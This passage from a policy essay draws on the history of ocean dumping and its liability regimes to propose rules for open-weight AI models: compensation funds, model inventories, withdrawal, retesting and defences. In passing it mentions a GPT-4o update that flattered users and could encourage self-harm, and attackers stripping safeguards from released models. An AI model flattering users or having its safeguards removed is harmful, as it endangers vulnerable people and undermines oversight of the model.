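Russia stopped objecting to the ban after it got help with what it lacked. Other agreements also offer their members help. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA supports members' peaceful use of nuclear energy and that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports peaceful uses of chemistry. Whether offering help would work for open-weight developers depends on why they publish their models.

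Chinese developers matter most here. For those that publish model weights partly because they are short of processors, the equivalent of the Murmansk plant would be computing power for hosting, provided in exchange for keeping the weights of the most dangerous models private. Beijing might be interested, because its main regulation on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", as Webster notes. A deal that included hosting capacity would offer China some of both, while one that only asked it to give up open releases would offer security at the expense of development.

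The difficulty is on the American side, because chips that host a model can also help train the next one. The United States tightened access to computing power in November 2026, and its officials would be reluctant to license chips without seeing what they ran. Both governments might accept a data centre in a third country, with an operator they both trusted and a licence limited to hosting, though neither has proposed one.

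The help would also have to be something its provider could withdraw. If Russia had dumped again, Japan could have withheld its money while most of the waste was still in the tanks. A developer that took a large grant and then published its model would have broken the whole agreement at once. Monthly access to computing power gives the developer a reason to keep its promise for as long as the danger lasts. But this would not persuade a company that publishes because it believes in openness, or one whose main aim is to undercut American prices.

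## Deciding who pays for delayed harm

Tests before a release will miss some dangers, so whoever writes the rule must also decide who compensates people harmed later. The dumping treaties offer little to copy, because governments promised in 1972 to work out who would be liable for damage from dumping and still haven't. The United States did make companies pay for chemical waste in the sea off Los Angeles, but it used a domestic law and acted decades after the waste went in.

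### A promise to negotiate

In Article X of the London Convention, which a resolution in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium restates, the parties committed to developing procedures for assessing liability for dumping and settling disputes about it. The procedures were to follow the principles of international law on when a state is responsible for damage to another state's environment or to "any other area of the environment", which would include the high seas. The article only committed governments to negotiate and gave nobody a right to compensation.

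Thirteen years later the parties to the London Dumping Convention still had no procedures, and they called for them again in their 1985 resolution on radioactive waste. Friends of the Earth International submitted a paper on liability to the October 1988 meeting. According to a minister's written answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 01 November 1988 vol 139 c563W* (1988), Britain and some other parties questioned whether a liability regime was needed or thought it premature. Britain stood to lose the most from one, because it had put far more radioactive waste into the Atlantic than anyone else. The parties agreed only to have a small team of lawyers review existing law.

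Existing law did not help victims much. Finn (1981), in *Ocean Disposal of Radioactive Wastes*, notes that a government might be liable for damage caused by private dumpers it had failed to restrain. The main precedent was the Trail Smelter arbitration, in which a tribunal made Canada pay for damage from a Canadian smelter's fumes in the United States. But Finn adds that sovereign immunity can protect a government's own actions from legal challenge, and governments or their agencies did much of the radioactive dumping.

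Legal experts from 13 parties discussed the question again in July 1991. Vogt (1991), an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, included their report in papers sent to an advisory committee. The IMO was then drafting a separate treaty on compensation for accidents with hazardous cargo, and some governments wanted that treaty to cover dumping too. They argued that victims of dumping, lawful or not, would find it hard to sue whoever had produced the waste.

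Most delegations on IMO's legal committee disagreed. They saw dumping as an industrial activity, whereas the new treaty was about transport. They also doubted that anyone would insure it, because the mutual associations through which shipowners cover each other did not regard dumping as a shared risk. Many of the dumping experts also wanted dumping left out of the new treaty. Some thought that dumping under a valid permit might not belong in a compensation regime, and some said that the parties to the dumping treaty should create any such regime.

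The experts had argued that drafting a liability regime for dumping was their job, but they saw no reason to discuss it further for the time being. They called it a matter of policy and offered to draft a regime if the parties told them to. Meanwhile, a UN working group on the hazardous waste trade had recommended that its own liability agreement exclude radioactive waste and incidents covered by any agreement on liability for dumping, although no such agreement existed.

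Article 15 of the London Protocol repeats the promise in nearly the same words, but it hasn't led to a liability regime either. Governments have had similar difficulty outside dumping. They adopted liability agreements for hazardous cargo in 1996 and the waste trade in 1999, but neither was in force by the end of 2024.

### What "polluter pays" commits a government to

The Protocol's second provision about money is weaker than it sounds. IMO's summary quotes its statement that "the polluter should, in principle, bear the cost of pollution", but in the full text of Article 3 these words only introduce the duty. Each party must "endeavour to promote" practices under which those it has authorized to dump pay for meeting the requirements on preventing and controlling pollution, with due regard to the public interest.

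Under the article, a port that wants to dump mud should pay for its own laboratory tests and monitoring. If the mud ruins a mussel farm twenty years later, the article doesn't require anyone to pay the farmer. It also applies only to authorized dumping, so it doesn't cover a company that dumped in secret. A government that followed the same principle for AI would make developers pay to test their models before release, which would be useful but wouldn't compensate people harmed later.

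### Why old harm rarely leads to a successful claim

Suppose a person in the most exposed group in Chartier and Menard's model develops cancer in 2150, when the dose peaks. That person receives 0.36 microsieverts a year from the Atlantic waste and, on average, about 2,400 from natural sources, so the waste accounts for roughly 0.015% of the total. Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. This claimant couldn't come close to showing that, even if the waste will cause some cancers, as the model predicts.

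The claimant also could not show whose waste it was, because several countries dumped in the Atlantic and the sea has mixed their waste. Courts have occasionally got round this problem. In 1980 California's supreme court let women injured by a drug their mothers had taken sue several manufacturers, with each liable in proportion to its market share, because nobody could tell which company had made which pills. But those women could prove that the drug had injured them, while the claimant here could not prove that the waste had caused the harm.

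Delay also makes claims harder to bring. Most legal systems set a deadline for claims, partly because witnesses die and records disappear. The company responsible may close, or sell its assets and leave its debts in a shell company. Some damage also has no obvious claimant. Nobody owns the animals on the floor of the high seas, and no government has a clear right to sue on their behalf if radioactivity harms them.

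### How the United States collected for DDT

The Montrose Chemical Corporation made the pesticide DDT in Los Angeles from 1947 to 1982. Until 1971 it put waste into the county's sewers, which emptied onto the shallow shelf off the Palos Verdes peninsula. Contractors also took its acid waste out by barge and dumped it in much deeper water.

Superfund, the 1980 American law eventually used against Montrose, removes several of the obstacles that would defeat a claim by the cancer patient of 2150. The government can recover cleanup costs without proving that a company was careless, even for waste disposed of before the law existed. If the harm can't be divided, one company may have to pay the whole bill and then pursue the others for their shares. Public authorities can also claim for damage to wildlife as trustees, even though nobody owns the animals.

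The federal and California governments sued in 1990. Even with this law, they nearly lost part of the case on timing. A judge threw out the claim for damage to natural resources in 1995 because it was too late, and an appeals court revived it two years later. The last of four settlements became final in 2001, thirty years after the discharges to the sewer stopped. Together they came to about $140 million:

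- $73 million from Montrose and companies connected with it
- $45.7 million from the county's sanitation districts and about 150 local governments
- $12 million from two other industrial companies, Potlatch and Simpson Paper
- $9.5 million from CBS, which had inherited the liabilities of the manufacturer Westinghouse

Almost a third of the money therefore came from local public bodies, whose sewers had carried the waste. Ratepayers and taxpayers paid at least some of that, although they hadn't made the DDT.

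The settlements initially set aside roughly $30 million for restoring wildlife and fishing, and much of the remaining money paid for work on the shelf and covered the governments' earlier costs. None of the money went to cleaning up the deep-water dumpsite, which got little public attention until 2020. Superfund also doesn't compensate individuals for illness, so people who had eaten contaminated fish received nothing under it.

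The conditions were also unusually good, because DDT is easy to identify, one local factory was the main source, and solvent companies had taken over the old liabilities. The result might have been different if the dumping had been licensed, since Superfund exempts releases that comply with certain federal permits, including permits for ocean dumping. Legislators writing an AI rule will likewise have to choose whether approval to publish a model protects the developer from claims. If it does, victims will bear the cost of any harm that the regulator failed to foresee, unless somebody else pays.

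### Who could be sued over an open model

At least four people or companies might be responsible when a published model does harm, and each has a plausible way out.

The user who commits the crime is the most clearly liable party but usually the least able to pay. An extortion gang may be abroad or impossible to identify. The person who modified the model may have published it under a pseudonym and may have no company or assets.

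The hosting site is easier to find, but in the European Union a site that stores other people's files is generally not liable for illegal content until it knows about the content and fails to act. American law protects online services from many claims over material that others supply, though it is unsettled whether a model file counts as such material.

That leaves the original developer, which is likely to have the most money. Its licence probably disclaims all liability, but that binds only people who accepted the licence, and a hospital patient did not accept it. The developer's better defences are that somebody else removed the safeguards and that a criminal's decision broke the chain of causation between the release and the injury.

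American courts have also been reluctant to apply product liability to published information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a chatbot go ahead, but the company behind the chatbot ran it on its own servers and dealt directly with the user.

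Legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Senator Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers disclose enough about those systems. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, lets the state seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the money goes to the state rather than to anyone who was hurt.

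### What the new European directive changes

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems. Claimants must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. Claimants can recover for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not for purely financial losses.

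Free and open-source software is excluded if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A university or hobbyist that publishes a model for free would normally qualify. A company is less likely to, because supplying something free of charge can still be commercial. A model whose open-weight licence restricts how people use it may not count as free and open-source software. A manufacturer that builds an excluded model into a commercial product is liable for the whole product.

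The time limits matter most for delayed harm. A person has three years to sue after learning, or having reason to learn, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, regardless of what the person knew. The ten-year limit rises to 25 years if the person couldn't sue in time because the injury was slow to appear.

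This extension was written for diseases like those caused by asbestos, whose symptoms appear long after exposure. It also fits some AI injuries. If an app built on an open model gives a patient the wrong dose in 2029 and the kidney damage shows only in 2040, the patient can still sue the maker of the app. But if a model goes unused for more than ten years and then injures someone in a single day, the injury isn't latent, and the ten-year limit has already passed.

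### A death in 2040

Suppose the company that makes Heron, the invented model from earlier, publishes the weights on 15 December 2026. In 2032 somebody using a pseudonym strips out the safeguards, trains the model further on hacking and posts the new version. In March 2040 a gang uses it to shut down a German hospital's network, and a patient in intensive care dies. The police seize a computer and match the file on it to Heron. The table follows the family's claim, and its American rows assume the same attack happened in the United States.

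| Claim | Is it in time? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive, against the developer | No. The ten years ended in December 2036, and the injury was not latent | Fails |
| EU directive, against the modifier | Yes. A substantial modification starts a new ten years, which end in 2042 | Fails if the modifier was not acting commercially, and nobody knows who it was |
| German negligence law, against the developer | Yes. For a death, the outer limit is 30 years from the wrongful act | The family must prove carelessness in 2026 and get past the gang's crime |
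| US product liability, against the developer | Depends on the state. Tennessee generally allows 10 years from the first purchase and Texas 15 years from the sale | Uncertain, since a free download may be neither a product nor a sale |
| A law modelled on Superfund | Yes, if legislators made it retroactive | Public authorities recover their costs, but the family gets nothing |

The German negligence claim is probably the family's best chance. The developer could hardly claim it didn't know people would remove the safeguards, because researchers had shown this many times before 2026. But it could argue that it followed normal practice at the time and that its tests showed little danger with the tools then available. A regulator's approval of the release, if there was one, would further help the defence. The family would also need the developer's internal test records from fourteen years earlier,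 and the company would have to still exist.

If Heron had been released one week earlier, it would have fallen under the previous directive, from 1985. That directive also has a ten-year limit, with no extension for latent injury, and doesn't clearly cover software.

### Strict liability and insurance

The simplest reform is strict liability, which would make a developer pay for certain harms from its model however careful it had been. A family harmed in 2040 would no longer have to prove what the developer should have known in 2026. Legislators would also have to specify that the developer stays liable when someone else modifies the model or uses it to commit a crime, or strict liability would change very little.

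The weakness of liability is that a company can't lose more than it has. A start-up worth €200 million that publishes a model capable of €5 billion of damage could pay for at most 4% of it. The start-up may behave almost as recklessly as if there were no liability, and the victims would go mostly unpaid.

Governments settled who pays for oil tanker spills by making insurance compulsory. Under a 1969 treaty, described in the papers that Vogt circulated, a shipowner is strictly liable for a spill up to a fixed amount and must carry insurance for that full amount. A second treaty in 1971 set up a fund that pays when the owner's share isn't enough. The limits have caused disputes. In 1990, the United States refused to join an updated version of these rules because it would have stopped American states from imposing unlimited liability.

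Insurance for an open model would have to work differently from insurance for a tanker. If an insurer finds a tanker unsafe when its cover comes up for renewal, the owner can keep the ship in port, but a developer can't take a published model out of use when its insurer declines to renew. The developer would have to buy the full cover at release, and that cover would have to last for decades. Few insurers would want to sell it without a record of losses to base a price on. At least some insurers are moving away from covering AI. In January 2026, standard American policy forms came into use that let insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability cover.

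### A fund paid before release

A fund would suit delayed harm better, because it could outlast the companies that paid into it. A victim would have to show that an attacker had used an open model, but not which one. Identifying the specific model can be hard because developers routinely build on each other's weights.

The fee could depend on pre-release test results, so that a developer that filtered dangerous material out of its training data would pay less. A model with a 1% chance of causing €5 billion of harm has an expected loss of €50 million, though the 1% would be a guess. If the harm would come around 2040 and the fund earned 3% a year above inflation, a payment of about €33 million in 2026 would cover that expected loss. But one actual disaster would use up the payments for a hundred such releases, so a government would have to guarantee the fund in its early years.

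American nuclear power operators share the cost of a major accident without building up a fund beforehand. Each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator has to contribute to the rest. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. Sharing the bill gives companies a reason to watch each other's safety, but it works only if they are still in business when the bill arrives. That is a safer assumption for nuclear operators, which are tied to large licensed plants, than for AI companies, which can disappear within a few years.

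### Would this end non-commercial release?

Supporters of open models can object that only rich companies could pay. The Swiss consortium that published its model, weights and data earns nothing from downloads. A bill for €33 million, or a requirement to buy insurance that no insurer would sell, would stop the consortium. The largest companies would carry on and face less competition.

A more basic form of the objection is that unlimited strict liability would discourage open release too much, especially by developers who ask for nothing in return. A company that sells access to a closed model collects some of the benefit as revenue, which it can use to pay for the harm. The developer of a free model gives nearly all the benefit away. If it must still pay for all the harm, it has a reason to withhold even a model that would do far more good than damage.

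Neither point justifies exempting every non-commercial developer, as the European directive does. A dangerous file is just as dangerous when a university publishes it, and companies could pass their riskiest releases to a friendly foundation. A better dividing line is the danger level above which models need permission. Developers of models below that level, which would include most academic and hobby projects, would pay no fee and would be subject to ordinary negligence law. If a non-commercial model exceeded that level, a public body that considered it worth releasing could pay the fee, which would at least make the cost visible to taxpayers.

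Companies that receive oil by sea, not shipowners, pay into the oil fund. Their closest equivalents for open models are the businesses that earn money from the models, such as cloud companies that rent out the hardware and large firms that build the models into their products. These businesses could also contribute, through a small levy on that revenue, which would spread the cost among those who benefit. The levy would also raise money from foreign models, because a cloud company selling a Chinese developer's model in Europe can't ignore a European fund, even if the developer does.

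The levy would do little to make developers more careful, because they wouldn't pay it. So a developer whose model is above the danger level should still pay a fee that rises with the measured risk, and should remain liable without limit if it hid test results or skipped the tests.

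## Dealing with what has already been released

The dumping bans apply only to new waste. Neither the 1993 amendments to the London Convention nor the London Protocol requires a government to bring back what its ships sank earlier. A rule on model releases would start in a similar position, because thousands of sets of weights are already public.

Radiation protection has a separate test for hazards that already exist. *Radiological Conditions of the Western Kara Sea* (IAEA, 1998) distinguishes a "practice", where someone can still choose not to introduce a source of radiation, from an "intervention", which deals with a source that is already there. An intervention must do more good than harm, counting its cost and the risk to the people who carry it out. So it may be best to leave a drum of radioactive waste on the seabed even if no official would let a ship dump it today.

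To decide what to do with material already dumped at sea, officials list what went in and where, survey the site to check the list, and estimate the risk of doing nothing. They can then leave the material alone, monitor it, cover it or retrieve it.

### Drums in the Northeast Atlantic

Records of Atlantic dumping document the total amounts well but the drums' locations poorly. Governments reported how much radioactivity they dumped, but until recently very few people had seen any of the more than 200,000 drums on the seabed. The submersible *Epaulard* identified six in 1985, according to GeoGarage (2025). Few expeditions have monitored the sites since 1995. OSPAR reports that they detected some releases, at levels too low to matter for health.

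A French-led project called NODSSUM began mapping the drums in summer 2025. Its autonomous submersible made 16 dives and mapped 3,355 drums over 163 square kilometres, at a depth of nearly 5,000 metres (IN2P3's *Unprecedented mapping of radioactive barrels in the North-East Atlantic*). These were less than 2% of the total, and some were damaged or corroded. The scientists also brought back 5,000 litres of water, 345 sediment cores and 34 fish and crustaceans, according to Subatech's *NODSSUM*, and their first checks showed nothing unusual.

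In June 2026 scientists made 20 dives to the drums in the submersible *Nautile*. CNRS's *Radioactive waste dumped in the Atlantic* reports that several drums had deteriorated badly and some had leaked. The team measured higher levels of radioactive substances typical of the waste than it had expected in the area, though they were low enough that it could handle the samples without major precautions. Subatech, a laboratory that took part, says the cruise has found no significant contamination so far. Both accounts can be true because instruments can detect a leak far too small to hurt anyone. More precise laboratory measurements were due to follow.

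The planners expected the drums to leak, so a leaking drum doesn't show that they were wrong. They were wrong if radioactivity is escaping much faster than they assumed, which the new samples may help to check.

NODSSUM does not plan to raise any drums. The Maritime Executive quotes the project as saying that this would be too complex logistically and of no scientific interest. Lifting corroded drums through five kilometres of water could also break them open and expose the crew to waste that now reaches almost nobody. Monitoring is the better choice, and OSPAR needs the results to update its information on old dumpsites (OSPAR's *2026 NODSSUM research cruise to historic dump site of low-level radioactive waste* (2026)).

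### Reactors in the Kara Sea

The first inventory of radioactive waste dumped in the Arctic was far too high. Russia's 1993 white paper estimated that the reactors and other high-level waste held 89 petabecquerels of radioactivity when the Soviet Union dumped them. The International Arctic Seas Assessment Project, which the IAEA ran from 1993 to 1996, obtained better information about how the reactors had operated and cut the estimate to 37. By 1994 decay had reduced the radioactivity to 4.7 petabecquerels, nearly half of it in a single container of spent fuel from the icebreaker *Lenin*.

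The 1994 totals from Sjoblom and Linsley imply that the Soviet Union dumped about twice as much radioactivity as all other countries combined. The revised figure for the reactors lowers the Soviet total to about 39 petabecquerels, somewhat less than the other countries' 46.

Surveys found raised radioactivity in the sediment within a few metres of some low-level waste containers, but no measurable increase in the outer parts of the fjords. To estimate future doses, the project's scientists considered three ways the high-level waste might escape, but they did not estimate how likely the two sudden releases were.

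| Scenario | Highest yearly dose to people who eat local seafood (microsieverts) | Highest yearly dose to soldiers patrolling the fjords (microsieverts) |
|---|---|---|
| The containers corrode gradually | Less than 0.1 | 700 |
| An accident in 2050 breaks open the icebreaker's waste | Less than 1 | 4,000 |
| A glacier crushes all the waste in the year 3000 | 0.3 | 3,000 |

Natural radiation gives the average person about 2,400 microsieverts a year. The estimate is for hypothetical soldiers who spend 100 hours a year on the shore. Over 1,000 years, the Arctic waste would give the world's population a collective dose of about 10 person-sieverts, compared with 3,000 from the Atlantic drums.

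The project then examined five ways of dealing with the *Lenin*'s fuel container. Salvage experts decided against injecting a sealant because filler already in the container might block the sealant. Building an underwater cavern would have cost too much for one object. Moving the container to the deep ocean risked losing it on the way, and the London Convention might have prohibited dumping it again. The remaining options were to cover it with concrete or bring it ashore.

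The work at sea would have cost $5–13 million for either option, and bringing the container ashore would have added large costs for transport and storage. The scientists put a monetary value on the radiation harm that the work would prevent, and calculated that it justified spending at most $200,000, one twenty-fifth of the lowest estimate.

They concluded that remediation was not warranted on radiological grounds, as long as Russia controlled access to the fjords. They left the political, economic and social considerations to the Russian government. They also recommended finding the high-level objects that nobody had yet located.

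### The plans to raise K-27 and K-159

Russia has repeatedly announced plans to raise some of the waste anyway. In 2020 the state nuclear company Rosatom said it would lift six objects within eight years, including the submarines K-27 and K-159 (The Moscow Times, 2020). By 2021 the work was expected to take 14 years and cost about $394 million (Digges, 2022, *War puts cleanup of Russia's radioactive wrecks on ice*). The war in Ukraine then stalled the plan. A presidential decree of February 2023 set a new deadline of 2031 to 2035.

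In autumn 2025 Rosatom said that the draft federal budget included money for raising the sunken nuclear submarines. The Barents Observer's *Moscow puts money on the table to raise nuclear subs* gives the amount as 30 billion roubles over three years, with preparations in 2026 and work at sea from 2027. *Russia plans to salvage sunken submarines* (Kubny, 2026) reported the same timetable in January.

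Nikitin (2025), in *Nuclear risks in the Russian Arctic during the war in Ukraine*, thinks Russia is very unlikely to raise either submarine in the foreseeable future. Russian designers showed a model of a suitable salvage ship in 2019, but nobody has reported any progress on it, and the shipyards that might build it are busy with naval submarines and icebreakers. Nikitin also suspects the money is for nuclear cleanup in general. Facilities on the Kola Peninsula could probably dismantle the submarines, so the main obstacle is getting them there.

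The case for raising K-159 is stronger than the case for K-27. The navy deliberately sank K-27 in the early 1980s in a fjord that the Arctic assessment covered. K-159 sank by accident in 2003, after the assessment, with about 800 kilograms of spent fuel aboard. It lies 238 metres down near important fishing grounds. An expedition in 2014 found no leak from its reactors. Norwegian researchers calculated that if all its caesium-137 escaped at once, levels in cod in the eastern Barents Sea could rise up to a hundredfold for two years. The fish would still meet international guidelines, but The Barents Observer notes that they could be hard to sell, a loss that an assessment based only on radiation doses would miss.

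Delay also makes recovery harder, because a badly corroded hull may break when a crane lifts it. If Russia intends to raise K-159, it should do so while the hull is still strong enough to be lifted.

### Munitions in the Baltic and North Seas

The case for retrieving munitions is often better. About 1.6 million tonnes of conventional munitions lie in German waters, about 1.3 million of them in the North Sea. The Baltic as a whole also holds about 40,000 tonnes of chemical munitions, mostly near the Danish island of Bornholm. The Allies had most of these weapons dumped after the Second World War. Some crews threw their cargo overboard before they reached the official site, so the records understate how widely the munitions are scattered.

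Salt water has been corroding the metal casings of the dumped munitions for eighty years, and the explosives inside are toxic. Researchers in Kiel found traces of them in nearly all their water samples from the southwestern Baltic, and estimated that about 3,000 kilograms were dissolved there. The concentrations were mostly low, but far more explosive is still inside the casings. Norwegian tests published in 2024 showed that amatol, a common wartime explosive, can become more sensitive to impact as it ages, so waiting could make recovery more dangerous.

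Blowing munitions up where they lie is quick but does damage. In 2019 the German navy and its allies detonated 42 old British mines in the Fehmarn Belt, and scientists later found blast injuries in several dead porpoises. Lifting the munitions intact is slower, and it removes a hard surface that animals live on. Researchers counted about five times as many animals per square metre on warheads in the Bay of Lübeck as on the surrounding mud.

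Germany has set aside €100 million for an initial recovery programme. In trials in the Bay of Lübeck that began in 2024, contractors used divers and remote-controlled machines to find, sort and pack munitions. The trials showed that recovery is practical, but Germany's specialised plant on land has little capacity to destroy the recovered munitions, so the next stage is a floating plant to destroy them at sea. Spread over all the munitions in German waters, €100 million is only about €63 a tonne, so it can pay for methods, equipment and the most urgent sites but not for a complete clean-up.

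### The DDT that was not in the barrels

The deep-water dumpsite off Los Angeles, which the DDT settlements did not address, shows how poor records can lead investigators to look for the wrong objects. In the 1980s, one investigator estimated from old disposal logs that contractors might have dumped half a million barrels of DDT waste there, so the public focused on the barrels when the site became widely known in 2020.

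In 2021 scientists from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography surveyed about 146 square kilometres of seabed with sonar and found more than 27,000 barrel-like objects. A 2023 survey showed that many objects in the area were munitions, including depth charges. Meanwhile, the US Environmental Protection Agency had reviewed the records and concluded that contractors had mostly poured the DDT waste straight into the sea from tank barges.

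Chemical tests support this conclusion. The sediment contains a lot of DDT, much of it barely broken down after more than half a century. But researchers reported in 2025 that concentrations did not rise closer to the barrels they sampled. Some barrels had pale rings around them, where strongly alkaline waste had hardened the mud and killed most of what lived in it. Nobody yet knows exactly what that waste was.

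Lifting every barrel would therefore have cost a great deal and left behind most of the DDT, which is spread through the sediment. Dredging could stir it back into the water. A log of what each barge carried, and how and where the crew discharged it, would have cost the company almost nothing. Without one, public agencies have had to pay for years of sonar surveys and chemical analysis to learn what is there.

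### Keeping an inventory of released models

A regulator could start an inventory of released AI models now. Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, but the regulator wouldn't need a full record for each one. It could concentrate on models dangerous enough that they would require permission under a new rule, and on the modified versions that people use most.

Each entry should identify the exact file and list its publisher, the earlier models it came from, the data the developer filtered out, the hardware it needs and its safety test results. The inventory should also hold a copy of the weights, so that researchers can retest the model if its official page disappears. Keeping copies would add little risk for models that anyone can already download, but the inventory should keep stolen or withdrawn models under tighter control.

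Developers have the best information about the models they have released, and regulators should ask for it early, before it is lost. Scientists could correct the Kara Sea inventory only because Russian authorities still had the reactors' operating histories. An AI company may close or lose its training records within a few years. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025 and found no report of developers using any technique for tracing the models after release.

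Tracing modified versions is the hardest part. A hash identifies only exact copies. Developers can build a hidden mark, or watermark, into the weights, but ordinary changes such as compression, fine-tuning or merging with another model can make current watermarks undetectable.

Comparing models' weights is more promising. Researchers have reconstructed family trees of models this way, and testing whether two particular models were trained independently takes little compute. Casper and colleagues warn that charting a whole platform would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive every day. Checking new models only against a watch list would take far fewer. If a hosting site receives 3,000 models a day and the list has 20 entries, the site needs 60,000 comparisons a day. These checks would still miss many models trained on another model's answers, because their weights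 may have nothing in common with the original's.

### What happens when a developer withdraws a model

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, is a good test of whether withdrawal works. Stanford researchers reported in December 2023 that the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion contained links to images of child sexual abuse. The company Runway removed the model from Hugging Face in August 2024 without a detailed explanation. Some programs that fetched it from Runway's page stopped working, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it, and users soon put a copy on the same site under almost the same name.

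In August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that generates long, realistic recordings of speech. In early September it disabled the official code repository because people had used the tool in ways it had not intended. By then other users had copied the code and the weights, and the permissive licence let them go on sharing both. Microsoft acted within weeks, so its failure to withdraw the model can't be blamed on a slow response.

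Developers can roll back hosted models. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and testers found that it could encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could return to the previous version, but could not reverse the release of its open-weight gpt-oss models.

Withdrawal can still reduce casual use. Someone who searches for the model may not find it, and companies may hesitate to build on a file that its developer has withdrawn. Hosting sites could help by blocking the original file and close copies, but sites have different rules. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, and users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

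A developer that withdraws a model should remove the files but keep the page, because users need the documentation and the page is the most obvious place to look for a warning. It should identify the withdrawn files, explain the problem and recommend a safer replacement. Ordinary users have a reason to switch, but criminals don't, so a replacement contains a model less effectively than a concrete cover contains a reactor.

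The Arctic assessment justified leaving the reactors alone partly because Russia could keep people out of the fjords, but no government can restrict access to a published model that way. A government that leaves a dangerous model in circulation, by choice or necessity, has to rely on knowing what the model can do and on making attacks harder.

### Retesting old models

Because assessments go out of date, a regulator should retest the models on its watch list at regular intervals, and whenever a much better training method or tool appears. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason in repeated steps, can raise the model's abilities well above what its developer advertised. They say this gap is poorly understood for open models.

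Heron, the invented model from earlier, shows how this might work. Volunteers using the altered version scored 37% on the laboratory planning tasks, and the developer predicted the score would stay below 45% for a year. Suppose a retest after ten months, using a new search tool, gives 52%. The prediction was wrong, and the regulator can't revoke the release.

The regulator can still act on the result. It could warn the companies that make DNA to order, ask health agencies to bring forward their preparations, and require the developer's next model to pass tests that include the new tool. These responses will be faster if the regulator has agreed on them beforehand. Heron's permit, for example, could have required the warning within a week of a score above 45%, and required the developer to pay for a full new assessment.

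Testing every altered version would be too expensive. Casper and colleagues describe evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem, made harder by the cost of fine-tuning each one to see what it can do. Regulators could run a cheap automatic test on popular versions and reserve the expensive tests for those that score unexpectedly well. This would miss a dangerous version that few people download, so regulators would also need reports from security companies and the police.

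### Strengthening defences before harm occurs

Defences are the closest thing to remediation for a released model, and they can protect more widely than retrieving waste does. Repairing a software flaw protects against every model that could have exploited it, as well as against human attackers, whereas raising one dumped reactor does nothing about the others.

In software, the most urgent task is to shorten the time between publishing a patch and installing it, because AI models can turn patches into working attacks, as GLM 5.3 did in a test with public Firefox patches. If an attacker needs one day to build an attack and users take fourteen days to update, most of them are exposed for up to thirteen days. Cutting the update time to three days would reduce that to two days. Developers can also hold back the details of a patch until most users have it, although this is difficult for open-source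 projects, which normally work in public.

Defenders can use the same open models to find software flaws before attackers do. Large companies will probably do so without help. Hospitals, small towns and the volunteers who maintain widely used software often lack the staff to check and install fixes, so public money would do more good if it went to them. Some old medical devices and industrial machines can't be updated, so their owners may have to disconnect them from the internet or replace them.

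Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for dangerous sequences. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft tested this defence against AI. They used openly available AI protein-design tools to rewrite the sequences of toxins and other dangerous proteins, and some of the screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers improved it, the software caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team did all this on computers, without making any of the proteins.

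This is an example of remediation after a release. The researchers found the gap and warned the companies before publishing, although nobody recalled the design tools. The remaining 3% and the companies that don't screen their orders are still weaknesses. Governments could require all suppliers to screen orders, and could improve disease surveillance and vaccine production, which would also help against natural outbreaks. Because these measures take time to build up, governments can't wait for a retest to show that a model has become dangerous.

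The IAEA's test for interventions also applies here. Some defences are expensive or intrusive, and a government shouldn't monitor everyone's computer to find the few people who misuse an old model. But many defences, unlike covering the *Lenin*'s fuel with concrete, would be worth paying for even if no open model ever caused a disaster.

### How the hazards age

The danger from the Kara Sea waste depends on how quickly corrosion releases radioactivity and how quickly decay reduces what is left to escape. In the project's best estimate, the combined leakage peaks within about a century at roughly 3,000 gigabecquerels a year (a gigabecquerel is a billion decays a second). It peaks again at a lower level after about 300 years, and for most of the remaining time it is between 2 and 20 gigabecquerels a year.

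Weights don't corrode or decay, so a copy of Heron kept until 2040 will be identical to the file its developer published. Its danger will depend on what people can do with it by then, what else they can get and how good the defences are. Newer open models can make it irrelevant, but only by giving attackers something better, so the total danger may still be rising.

Old models can also stay in use long after better ones appear. Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on an ordinary gaming computer, and users have built thousands of add-ons for it. Three years after their release, the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion were still among the models people commonly used to make deepfakes, according to 2025 research cited by Casper and colleagues.

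A regulator should therefore not drop a model from its watch list just because it is old or scores badly against the latest ones. Suppose volunteers score 60% on the planning tasks with a newer open model and 52% with Heron. If the newer model needs a rack of expensive processors and Heron runs on a single one, Heron may still be more dangerous. The regulator could safely stop retesting Heron once another model was at least as capable and just as cheap to run, easy to alter and freely available, because defences strong enough for that model should also work against Heron.

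## Changing the rules as technology changes

A regulator that retests released models will sometimes find that its danger levels are out of date. If those levels are part of an international agreement, the regulator can't correct them alone. The dumping treaties have one procedure for changing their annexes and another for changing their articles. Changes to the annexes take effect about three months after a vote. No change to the articles has yet taken effect under either treaty, although the parties to the Convention first used the procedure for articles in 1978.

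### What happens when a government does nothing

Most of the detailed rules are in annexes. Under Article 22 of the Protocol, IMO must send a proposed annex change to the parties at least six months before the meeting that considers it. Two-thirds of the parties voting must approve it. The change binds every party 100 days after approval, except those that have declared they can't accept it. Those parties can still accept it later. The Convention has a similar rule.

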